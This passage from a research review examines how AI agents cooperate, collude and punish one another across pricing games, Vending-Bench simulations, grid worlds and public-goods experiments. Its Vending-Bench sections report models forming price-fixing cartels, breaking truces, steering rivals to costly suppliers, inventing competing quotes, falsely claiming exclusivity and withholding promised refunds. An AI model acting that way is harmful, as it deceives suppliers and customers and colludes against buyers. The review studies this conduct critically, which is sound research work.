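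This arrangement lasted because the seller with the higher price seldom responded to being undercut. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers cut their own price after just over half of new undercuts. Later, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time, Claude 18 percent and DeepSeek 31 percent. Lee counts any undercut of a cent or more, so these rates don't rule out a harsher response to a large cut. A forced-deviation test, in which the experimenter makes one seller cut its price sharply, would settle whether sellers respond that way.

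At the average prices, a Gemini seller that matched DeepSeek's price of 1.79 would have immediately raised its own profit by about 12 percent, so reluctance to bear the cost of punishing can't explain why the Gemini sellers didn't respond.

Four of the 20 Gemini-only runs are even harder to explain by threats. In each, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the Nash profit, while describing this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A permanent price war would have more than doubled their profits. A seller that alone cut its price to 1.70 would have earned about 15 times as much in that period. Nobody needed to punish these sellers to keep them from cutting prices, because they had stopped trying other prices.

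These are the cheapest models, with reasoning set to the minimum, and the ranking will probably change with the next releases. Still, the results show that an agent can lose a good part of its earnings to a rival for 150 periods without responding. This counts against the expectation that self-interest alone will make agents police one another.

### Agents that can write to each other

The sellers in these markets could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, runs a simulation in which rivals can also email each other. In its single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, a model receives $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

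In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can trade goods and transfer money. TechFeed reports that the agents in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they went by human pseudonyms. Each agent's score is its final bank balance.

The February 2026 round matched Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one partner. In an email quoted by Inc., Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another. It may therefore have recruited them one by one, which could explain why the two accounts differ. Futurism reports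 that Opus 4.6 also gave its partners bad advice, steering them to expensive suppliers.

Later models differed in how readily they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next model tested, was the only one to initiate price collusion in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

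Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This power differs from the threat of a price war because a seller that controls its rival's supply can punish the rival by withholding stock, and the rival has no equivalent threat. Agents that start with the same money and similar abilities can therefore become unequal during the game.

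### Price floors, broken truces and complaints

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

A one-cent price cut matters more here than in the pricing game, because the machines stand in the same place and can sell the same drinks. If buyers always choose the cheapest bottle and the three sellers would otherwise split the sales equally, Sol's cut nearly triples its profit on those drinks until someone responds. If everyone then sold at cost for two days as punishment, Sol would lose slightly more than it gained from one day of undercutting.

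TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also identified price-fixing at one point as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up the products or setting price floors.

Opus 5 broke truces and still finished with about 7,000 dollars, according to TechFeed, compared with about 7,400 for Sol and 3,200 for Kimi. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, 11,182 dollars, but that figure is its score in the single-player version. The balances don't show whether breaking truces made a model more money, because the models also differ in how well they buy stock and set prices. To find out, Andon Labs would have to rerun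 a round from just before a broken truce and make the model keep the truce.

The agents have little reason to keep a truce late in the year, because only the final balance counts and there is little future profit left to lose in a price war. Email helps them agree on a price, which the sellers in the earlier experiments had to find by trial and error, but breaking a promise made by email carries no penalty in itself.

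Customers and suppliers did badly whether or not the rivals kept their agreements. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and paid customers only 8.54 dollars in refunds across six Arena runs. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent price reduction after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also ordered from others. TechRadar reports that the same model promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Both Opus 4.6 cases seem to come from the single-player version, so competition between agents can't fully explain the misbehaviour. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misbehaviour was more pronounced in the Arena and that the models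 knew they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to tell how they would treat real customers.

Besides retaliating, agents in the July round could report problems to management. TechRepublic's commentary warns that when such a channel is weak, an agent may learn that complaints don't change the outcome. Even if management responded, it would have to decide whose interests to protect. A seller might complain about a broken price floor, which amounts to asking management to enforce a cartel, or it might report the price-fixing itself, which helps the customers.

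## Shared resources: restraint, exclusion and learned sanctions

Sellers who hold back do so at their buyers' expense, but agents that share a fishery or a pasture have a better reason for restraint, because what they leave behind grows. Researchers first studied this with neural networks trained from scratch in grid worlds, simple two-dimensional video games in which an agent sees the pixels around it and can move, turn and fire a beam at other agents. These networks start without any knowledge of rules or punishment, so any motive to sanction must come from experience or from the rewards the designers chose. Language models start with human ideas about sharing, but the best-known experiment gave them no direct way to punish anyone.

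### Removing competitors

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents on a map with patches of apples. An apple regrows faster when more apples remain nearby. Regrowth takes about 10 time steps on average with five or more neighbouring apples, and about 100 with only one or two. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

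The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent received any reward or penalty for this, but the target lost time it could have spent collecting apples, and the shooter lost a little time chasing and aiming.

Each agent learned by Q-learning, with a neural network in place of the table. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at harvesting them, and the agents learned not to use the beam. Then they became good at harvesting. At the worst point, they had taken all the apples on the map about halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

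From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to remove neighbours when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves, and they gradually began to do so when apples were less scarce too. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were on the map at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove each other, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

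Agents used the beam to remove competitors. This preserved the apples, but it was hardly enforcement, because an agent that harvested carefully was still a competitor. The results give no evidence that agents fired more at those that overharvested, so an agent had no reason to expect that restraint would protect it.

In another run, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It kept to a small part of the map, drove the other agents out and harvested sustainably there, while they depleted the rest of the map. An agent that guards a territory gets the full benefit of the apples it leaves to grow. An agent alone on a map also learned to harvest sustainably. Some human fishing communities have divided their waters in a similar way.

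When all the agents had the beam, rooms with a single entrance were easy to guard and led to much more inequality than rooms with several entrances or an open map. The first agent to learn how to guard a room took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the rooms were equally rich, but never did when one room was richer than the rest.

Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that didn't, no matter how many others used it. Every agent therefore had an incentive to use it, although the group would have earned the most if seven of them had not used it.

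### A pointless rule as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to enforce a rule that someone else has chosen, in their paper *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Groups of eight agents collected plentiful berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Because of this delay, agents without a rule never learned to avoid the pink berries.

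In a second condition, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour. The other agents could see the change, but it could not. When one agent zapped another, the shooter normally lost 20 points and the target lost 35. A shooter that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points instead, nearly as much as from eating four berries. Agents learned to avoid the poison, and once they had, the group earned more than it did without the rule, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

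In a third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. These groups broke the rules more often at first and punished more. Later they spent less time poisoned than groups with only the useful rule, and they also earned more for a period in the middle of training.

The extra rule helped because it gave agents more practice at punishing, which takes the same skills whatever the offence: spotting the mark, chasing the offender and aiming. Once the others punish quickly and reliably, an agent that eats a pink berry soon loses 35 points, which is much easier to learn from than a delayed drop in the points it earns. Consistent with this, agents first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at zapping marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries.

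Köster and colleagues checked this by placing single agents in an empty room with one marked agent. Agents trained with the extra rule were quicker to zap it. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, more punishment early in training correlated with less poisoning later (−0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be chance.

The 15 points reward agents for punishing, so second-order free riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others, can't arise. There is no first-order free riding either, since a pink berry harms only the agent that eats it. Köster and colleagues therefore show how agents become good at enforcement when someone else provides the incentive. Their agents learned to enforce both the pointless rule and the useful one. Whoever decides which acts earn a mark also decides whom the enforcement protects, so a designer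 could use it to protect people outside the group.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned what to punish from a shared public record rather than a fixed list of offences. The record covered every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier did not.

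In one of their two games, sixteen agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries grow faster when their colour makes up a larger share of the total, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to recognise.

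Groups with classifiers earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from being zapped and excluding the artificial bonus. They zapped each other at least as often as ordinary learners did, so the improvement came from their choice of targets. They became more likely to zap free riders and agents that planted a minority colour than agents that planted the dominant colour. This looks much more like enforcement than the fights over apples did, although we can't tell from the frequency of zapping whether free riding was still worthwhile.

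The agents' early zapping was more or less random, but it determined which norm they ended up with, because the classifiers picked up weak patterns in it and the bonus reinforced those patterns. Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after a while. When training continued, earnings in the second game, where agents clean up pollution, rose sharply and then fell back. One possible explanation is that successful punishment eliminates the offence, so the record no longer contains examples of it. The classifier then loses the ability to judge the offence, and the offence returns. Similarly, the pricing models that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat had never encountered a price cut.

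A public record could give people some influence over the agents. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that people could use the same channel as the machines, for instance when human drivers honk at self-driving cars. The agents would then learn from people's disapproval as well as from each other's.

| Study | What the designers built in | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | A beam that removes an agent for 25 steps, with no reward for using it | That removing competitors pays, and how to hold a territory |
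| Köster and colleagues | The list of offences, a mark on offenders and a bounty for zapping them | How to catch offenders, then how to avoid offending |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for punishing what the group punishes and a penalty for punishing anything else | Which behaviour the group punishes, and how to avoid punishment |

No agents in these studies learned from the game's own rewards to punish cheats at a loss to themselves. The students who paid to punish free riders in the public goods game were already prone to anger at cheating. The designers of the grid worlds had to build in a substitute for that anger, and when they didn't, the agents fought over apples.

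### Language models on a lake, a pasture and a river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a resource for up to twelve months. The fishing scenario works like the earlier example of a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, except that the remaining fish double every month instead of every season. In the pasture scenario, the agents decide how many sheep to graze, and each sheep eats one hectare of grass a month. In the pollution scenario, they run factories, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes one percent of a river. The arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios, and the resource collapses for good if less than 5 percent of it remains.

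Each month the agents choose their harvests privately and at the same time. Everyone then sees what each agent took, and they talk.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Each model was run five times in each of three scenarios, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted the full year. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, never succeeded, and in most of their runs the resource ran out within the first month. The five Llama-3 agents took an average of 20 units each, which used up the whole stock at once. With restraint, each could have collected 120 over the year.

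Selfishness alone does not explain this behaviour, since even a purely selfish agent benefits from having fish to catch next month. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed to work out the long-term effects of their harvests. In support, they found a correlation of 0.83 between how well a model formed beliefs about the other agents and how long its groups survived.

They then added a prompt that made the agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and groups survived significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording: if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which the prompt specified, "the shared resources will decrease next month". The prompt therefore did the key calculation for the agents as well as appealing to their sense of fairness, and either could explain the improvement.

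Communication also reduced overuse of the resource by 21 percent, and 62 percent of what the agents said was negotiation. They could not fine or exclude anyone, so they could respond to an agent that took too much only by talking to it or overharvesting in return.

Piatti and colleagues tested how well this worked by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. With so few runs, this could be chance, but the average harvest per agent also fell from 66 to 35 units, and the harvests became much less equal.

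In one run that went well, the newcomer took a lot in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. They may have persuaded it by explaining rather than by applying pressure. The newcomer had joined without knowing what had happened before, and even a selfish agent has its own reasons to fish less once it learns how the lake works.

If the newcomer hadn't listened, the other agents could have saved the lake only by catching less themselves. Suppose the lake is full and the newcomer takes 30 tonnes every month. The agents can take a total of 50 tonnes a month without depleting the lake, so the other four would be left with 5 tonnes each, a sixth of the newcomer's catch.

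Researchers have since added institutions to the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines self-governance in a GovSim commons. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) adapted the fishery so that agents can report one another.

### A fair share, whatever the risk

Newer models are better at restraint, but they don't necessarily adjust it to the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game that economists and biologists use to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's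 savings with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). These amounts are equal when p is one half. At a risk of 10 percent, the group does best by giving nothing, with an expected 36 units each. At 90 percent, giving nothing leaves each player an expected 4 units, so the group should reach the target exactly.

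Human players responded to this difference in the original experiment. Half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent, and none did at 10 percent. With the standard prompt, four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave generously at zero risk, where giving helps nobody.

The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording changed little. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence to the neutral version telling the player that only its own final cash mattered. The table shows average contributions among copies of the same model. The last column covers all risk levels.

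| Model | Zero risk, standard prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated | Groups reaching the target, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 100% |

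Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly changed from low giving at low risk to a fair share at high risk. A very cautious player might contribute 20 units to avoid even a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so constant contributions above zero risk don't prove a fixed habit. But caution can't explain giving at zero risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they kept giving the same amount.

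Grok's groups all reached the target, but they kept paying after reaching it early and lost 80 percent of what they could have earned.

To test whether the models respond to other players, Huynh and colleagues had each one play with five scripted partners that always gave 0 or always gave 4. Partners that give 0 put the target out of reach after six or seven rounds, and partners that give 4 reach it on their own. After either point, any further contribution is wasted, whatever a player believes about its partners.

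| Model | Units given in the whole game, partners give 0 | Units given in the whole game, partners give 4 | Given after the outcome was settled, partners give 0 | Given after the outcome was settled, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
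| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk explained hardly any. Claude came closest to reciprocating, giving about twice as much to generous partners as to stingy ones. GPT took advantage of generous partners by giving them less than it gave stingy ones. Gemini gave roughly its usual 2 per round to partners that gave nothing, until the target could no longer be reached. Qwen gave the most to the partners that gave the least.

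### When one member is different

When every member of a group gives only its fair share, the group misses the target if one member gives less. Groups made up only of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Claude or Grok made up for the missing contribution because they tended to give more than their share.

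No matter how the game ends, a player that gives less than its groupmates earns at least as much as they do. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that tend to copy whoever earns more. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen became the most common model, and at a risk of 90 percent this lowered the success rate to 47 percent, compared with 76 percent for models picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini became the most common model at moderate and high risk. Agents there also compare themselves with members of other groups, and groups without a defector do well.

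### Restraint from within and restraint from others

The Gemini agents were already restrained when they entered the game. They kept contributing alongside partners that contributed nothing, so fear of losing their partners' cooperation can't have been the reason. In the apple world, the beam imposed restraint from outside, and the restraint largely disappeared when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam.

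Agents that restrain themselves need no monitoring, and their restraint could also protect people who have no power to punish them. But this restraint depends on training and instructions. Adding one sentence about cash to the neutral wording cut Claude's giving at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3. A single agent with different habits can also ruin the result for everyone. Others can impose restraint on selfish agents, but this protects only what the punishers care about or what a designer rewards them for protecting.

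The hope that AI systems will keep one another in check relies on the second kind, and it assumes that agents respond to the losses they incur by cheating. Qwen's missed payment makes this doubtful for at least one model. At a 90 percent risk, skipping the last round saves Qwen 2 units but cuts its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. An agent that ignores a loss this large might also ignore a fine. Experiments in which language models can pay to punish one another test whether anyone will impose the fine and whether it works.

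## Whether language models pay to punish

The students in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game gave up money to punish free riders, and their groups contributed more as a result. Several teams have since offered language-model agents the same choice. Some models punished, but seldom in a way that made free riding unprofitable, and the most generous groups mostly gave rewards.

### How one missing punisher changes the outcome

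In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, seven agents receive 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, so each contributed token returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to every member. If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the free rider keeps its 20 tokens and forgoes the 4.6 that they would have returned to it, so it gains 15.4. Each of the other six loses 4.6.

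Agents can then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes three from the target. If all six other agents spend one token each, the free rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If one of the six keeps its token, becoming a second-order free rider, the original free rider loses only 15 and ends up 0.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed.

But punishing can benefit the punisher. A single agent could supply all the punishment needed by spending six tokens. Each round of free riding costs that agent 4.6 tokens, so it would recover the six tokens if the free rider contributed for two more rounds. If it expects the free rider to respond and nobody else to pay, even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to punish early in a long game, though not in the last round.

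### Rewards in place of punishment

The agents played 15 rounds. In each round they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, and then decided how much to contribute to their own group's pot. Members of the sanctioning group could then punish another member or spend one token to give another member one token. Every agent had 20 further tokens for this stage and kept what it didn't spend. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so nobody could recognise an earlier offender.

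The design follows an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) in which people often avoided the sanctioning group at first and later moved to it. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | near 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 | not given |
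| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
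| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. A model with a low ratio of punishment to reward may still have punished, though. Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four, so earnings roughly indicate how much agents punished. GPT-4o agents earned almost exactly what their contributions imply, so they can hardly have punished at all. Llama agents earned 46.8 tokens when their contributions imply 51.2, a gap that corresponds to about one punishment token per agent per round. Their ratio is low because they gave so many rewards. At the high reasoning setting, o3-mini agents each spent nearly three tokens per round on punishment and ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

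Rewards can deter free riding too. If every member gives three tokens to each full contributor and nothing to free riders, a free rider forgoes 18 tokens, as many as it would lose if six members punished it. Withholding the reward even saves the other members tokens. This works only if agents withhold rewards from those who contribute little, which can't be observed in a group without free riders. One Llama agent planned to "reward all agents equally", which gives nobody a reason to contribute.

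Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran single games with different rules. Llama agents still contributed 18.8 when a punishment token took only one token from its target instead of three, and 18.5 when punishing cost three tokens instead of one. Contributions should have fallen in these games if fear of punishment had kept them up. These agents seem to have been disposed to contribute, although the rewards remained in place and may have helped.

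### Why some reasoning models free-rode

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of the five reasoning set-ups had many free riders, while o3-mini at its low and medium settings mostly contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. The finding that reasoning undermines cooperation rests mainly on o1-mini, because the other two set-ups with many free riders had only one run each.

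To find out why, the experimenters had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Of o1-mini's explanations, 36 percent cited equilibrium strategies and 28 percent the advantages of free riding, compared with 4 percent and almost none for the cooperative models. About nine in ten of the cooperative models' explanations argued for fostering cooperation, but more than four in five cited maximising their own payoff, so these models weren't simply altruistic. They expected their contributions to influence others, whereas o1-mini mostly didn't.

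Punishment can drive an agent away instead of making it contribute more, as happened with one o1-mini agent. It joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens. According to its own later account, punishment left it with about −10.7 tokens for the round. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing, and by round 6 had settled on free riding as its strategy.

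This served the agents' own interests poorly. An agent that leaves the sanctioning group also loses its share of that group's pot, and it earns 40 tokens in a group where nobody contributes. Groups of o1-mini agents averaged 39.8 tokens, seven fewer than groups of Llama agents. In single runs with other settings, o1-mini contributed even less when a higher multiplier made contributing cheaper. It free-rode 46 percent of the time, down from 69, when the prompt described a community project and called the sanctioning group "accountable".

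*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared cooperation and punishment in reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites this work alongside the o1-mini results as evidence that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. This makes it less likely that the free-riding is a quirk of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

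### Punishing the wrong agents

Teo ran a closer copy of the standard human experiment, with the same group size, returns and number of rounds as Fehr and Gächter's game. In one condition, agents could punish each other, again paying one token to remove three from the target. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. In the human comparison data, the option to punish raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

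The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. Punishment aimed at free riders would make this number negative.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
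| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment for models of every size. Three of the models punished generous agents more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Without punishment, the models were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens in the last round, which left them less room to improve than people had and makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is. But the largest model had plenty of room to contribute more and directed its punishment roughly correctly, and its contributions didn't rise either.

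Some people also punish high contributors, which researchers usually interpret as revenge by free riders against those who had punished them. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo adds that the pattern was already there in the first round, before any agent had been punished. This is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model started by punishing low contributors and reversed later.

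To check whether the models were reacting badly to the word "punishment", Teo renamed it "deduction", "fee" or "points" and left the payoffs unchanged. No label consistently led to higher contributions, and at some model sizes "punishment" led to the highest. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost lowered contributions and its name did not. The label still affected contributions, however. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the final contribution was 5.9 tokens under "points" and 10.7 under "punishment", a difference more than twice as large as the effect of introducing punishment at all.

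Teo warns that the direction of the punishment changed with model size and with wording, and treats it as a secondary result that needs replication. The program that read the agents' answers also counted any answer it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The contribution prompts, as Teo reprints them, list past contributions and earnings but don't mention punishment. If agents in the punishment condition saw the same text, they could have noticed a fine only as an unexplained drop in their earnings, which could explain why fines didn't change what they contributed.

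### Rules that agents write for themselves

A group might adopt a rule that requires its agents to punish, even if they don't punish well individually. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (*Internal vs. External*, 2026) let groups of six agents write their own rules in three settings: a public goods game, a grid world where agents gather resources, and a barter market. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Every ten turns, each agent could propose two changes to the rules, and the group voted on them without discussion. There were ten runs in each setting.

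No group adopted a rule telling agents to pay to punish one another. But in 29 of the 30 runs, the group adopted penalties that some authority would impose, such as a five percent deduction for contributing too little. The simulation had no such authority, and the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply.

For comparison, the experimenters used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a set of rules and keeps the versions that score well in simulated games. For the public goods game, the search arrived at three rules:

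- Contribute all 10 tokens every round.
- Spend one token to punish a player who contributed less than 10 in the previous round.
- Announce each round that you will contribute 10.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. But the groups adopted penalties in nearly every run, so reluctance to sanction can't be the whole explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The instructions for the evolutionary search described the punishment option and its price, and the instructions for evaluating the rules included a question about whether punishment was "strategic rather than wasteful". The prompt for proposing rules didn't mention the option, although the agents knew of it from playing. The barter market had no punishment action at all, so its ten runs provide little evidence about whether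 models pay to punish.

The evolved rules worked well as long as cooperation was worthwhile. The experimenters then lowered the multiplier without changing those rules. At 1.0, contributing gains the group nothing, and at 0.75, players who all contribute their 10 tokens each get back 7.5. The scores in the table mostly reflect the players' wealth relative to what full contribution would earn. That benchmark falls with the multiplier, so scores are comparable only within a row.

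| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. They required agents to contribute under threat of punishment, and agents kept contributing nearly everything to a project that destroyed a quarter of what they put in.

The threat of punishment probably had little effect, though. Groups with the evolved rules contributed almost everything, so there was hardly ever anyone to punish. The instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough on its own. Running the evolved rules without the punishment rule would settle whether it was.

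Groups without rules did punish, although the appendix lists spending on punishment as zero in every public goods run. The scores it reports are inconsistent with zero spending. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, so only punishment can make a group poorer. Groups without rules ended up about 13 percent poorer than they would have been without punishment, which corresponds to nearly 60 tokens spent on punishment per run. Groups that voted on rules spent about 11, and groups with the evolved rules spent almost none.

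The players probably punished rivals to survive, with little regard for free riding. An overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so it helped to spend one token to take three from a rival. The agents in the apple world had a similar motive when they removed their competitors.

The same calculation suggests that the groups that voted contributed about 3.5 of their 10 tokens both at a multiplier of 1.5 and at 0.75, where contributing was wasteful, although Niranjani and colleagues credit them with adjusting their rules to the incentives. At 0.75, they scored better than the groups without rules because they spent much less on hurting one another.

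### Paying for sanctions in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested costly sanctions in a barter economy. Each of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming one raised it by 3. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Starting in round 51 of 200, the experimenters added scripted agents that always cheated, and there were 16 of them by the end.

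The agents could send messages in all eight runs, and each run added a different institution or none. In the run with costly sanctions, an agent could anonymously spend one unit of its own payoff to take three from anyone, and the market announced the sanction. This run ranked last, with honest agents earning an average of 685 over the whole game, compared with 1,209 in the run with messages only.

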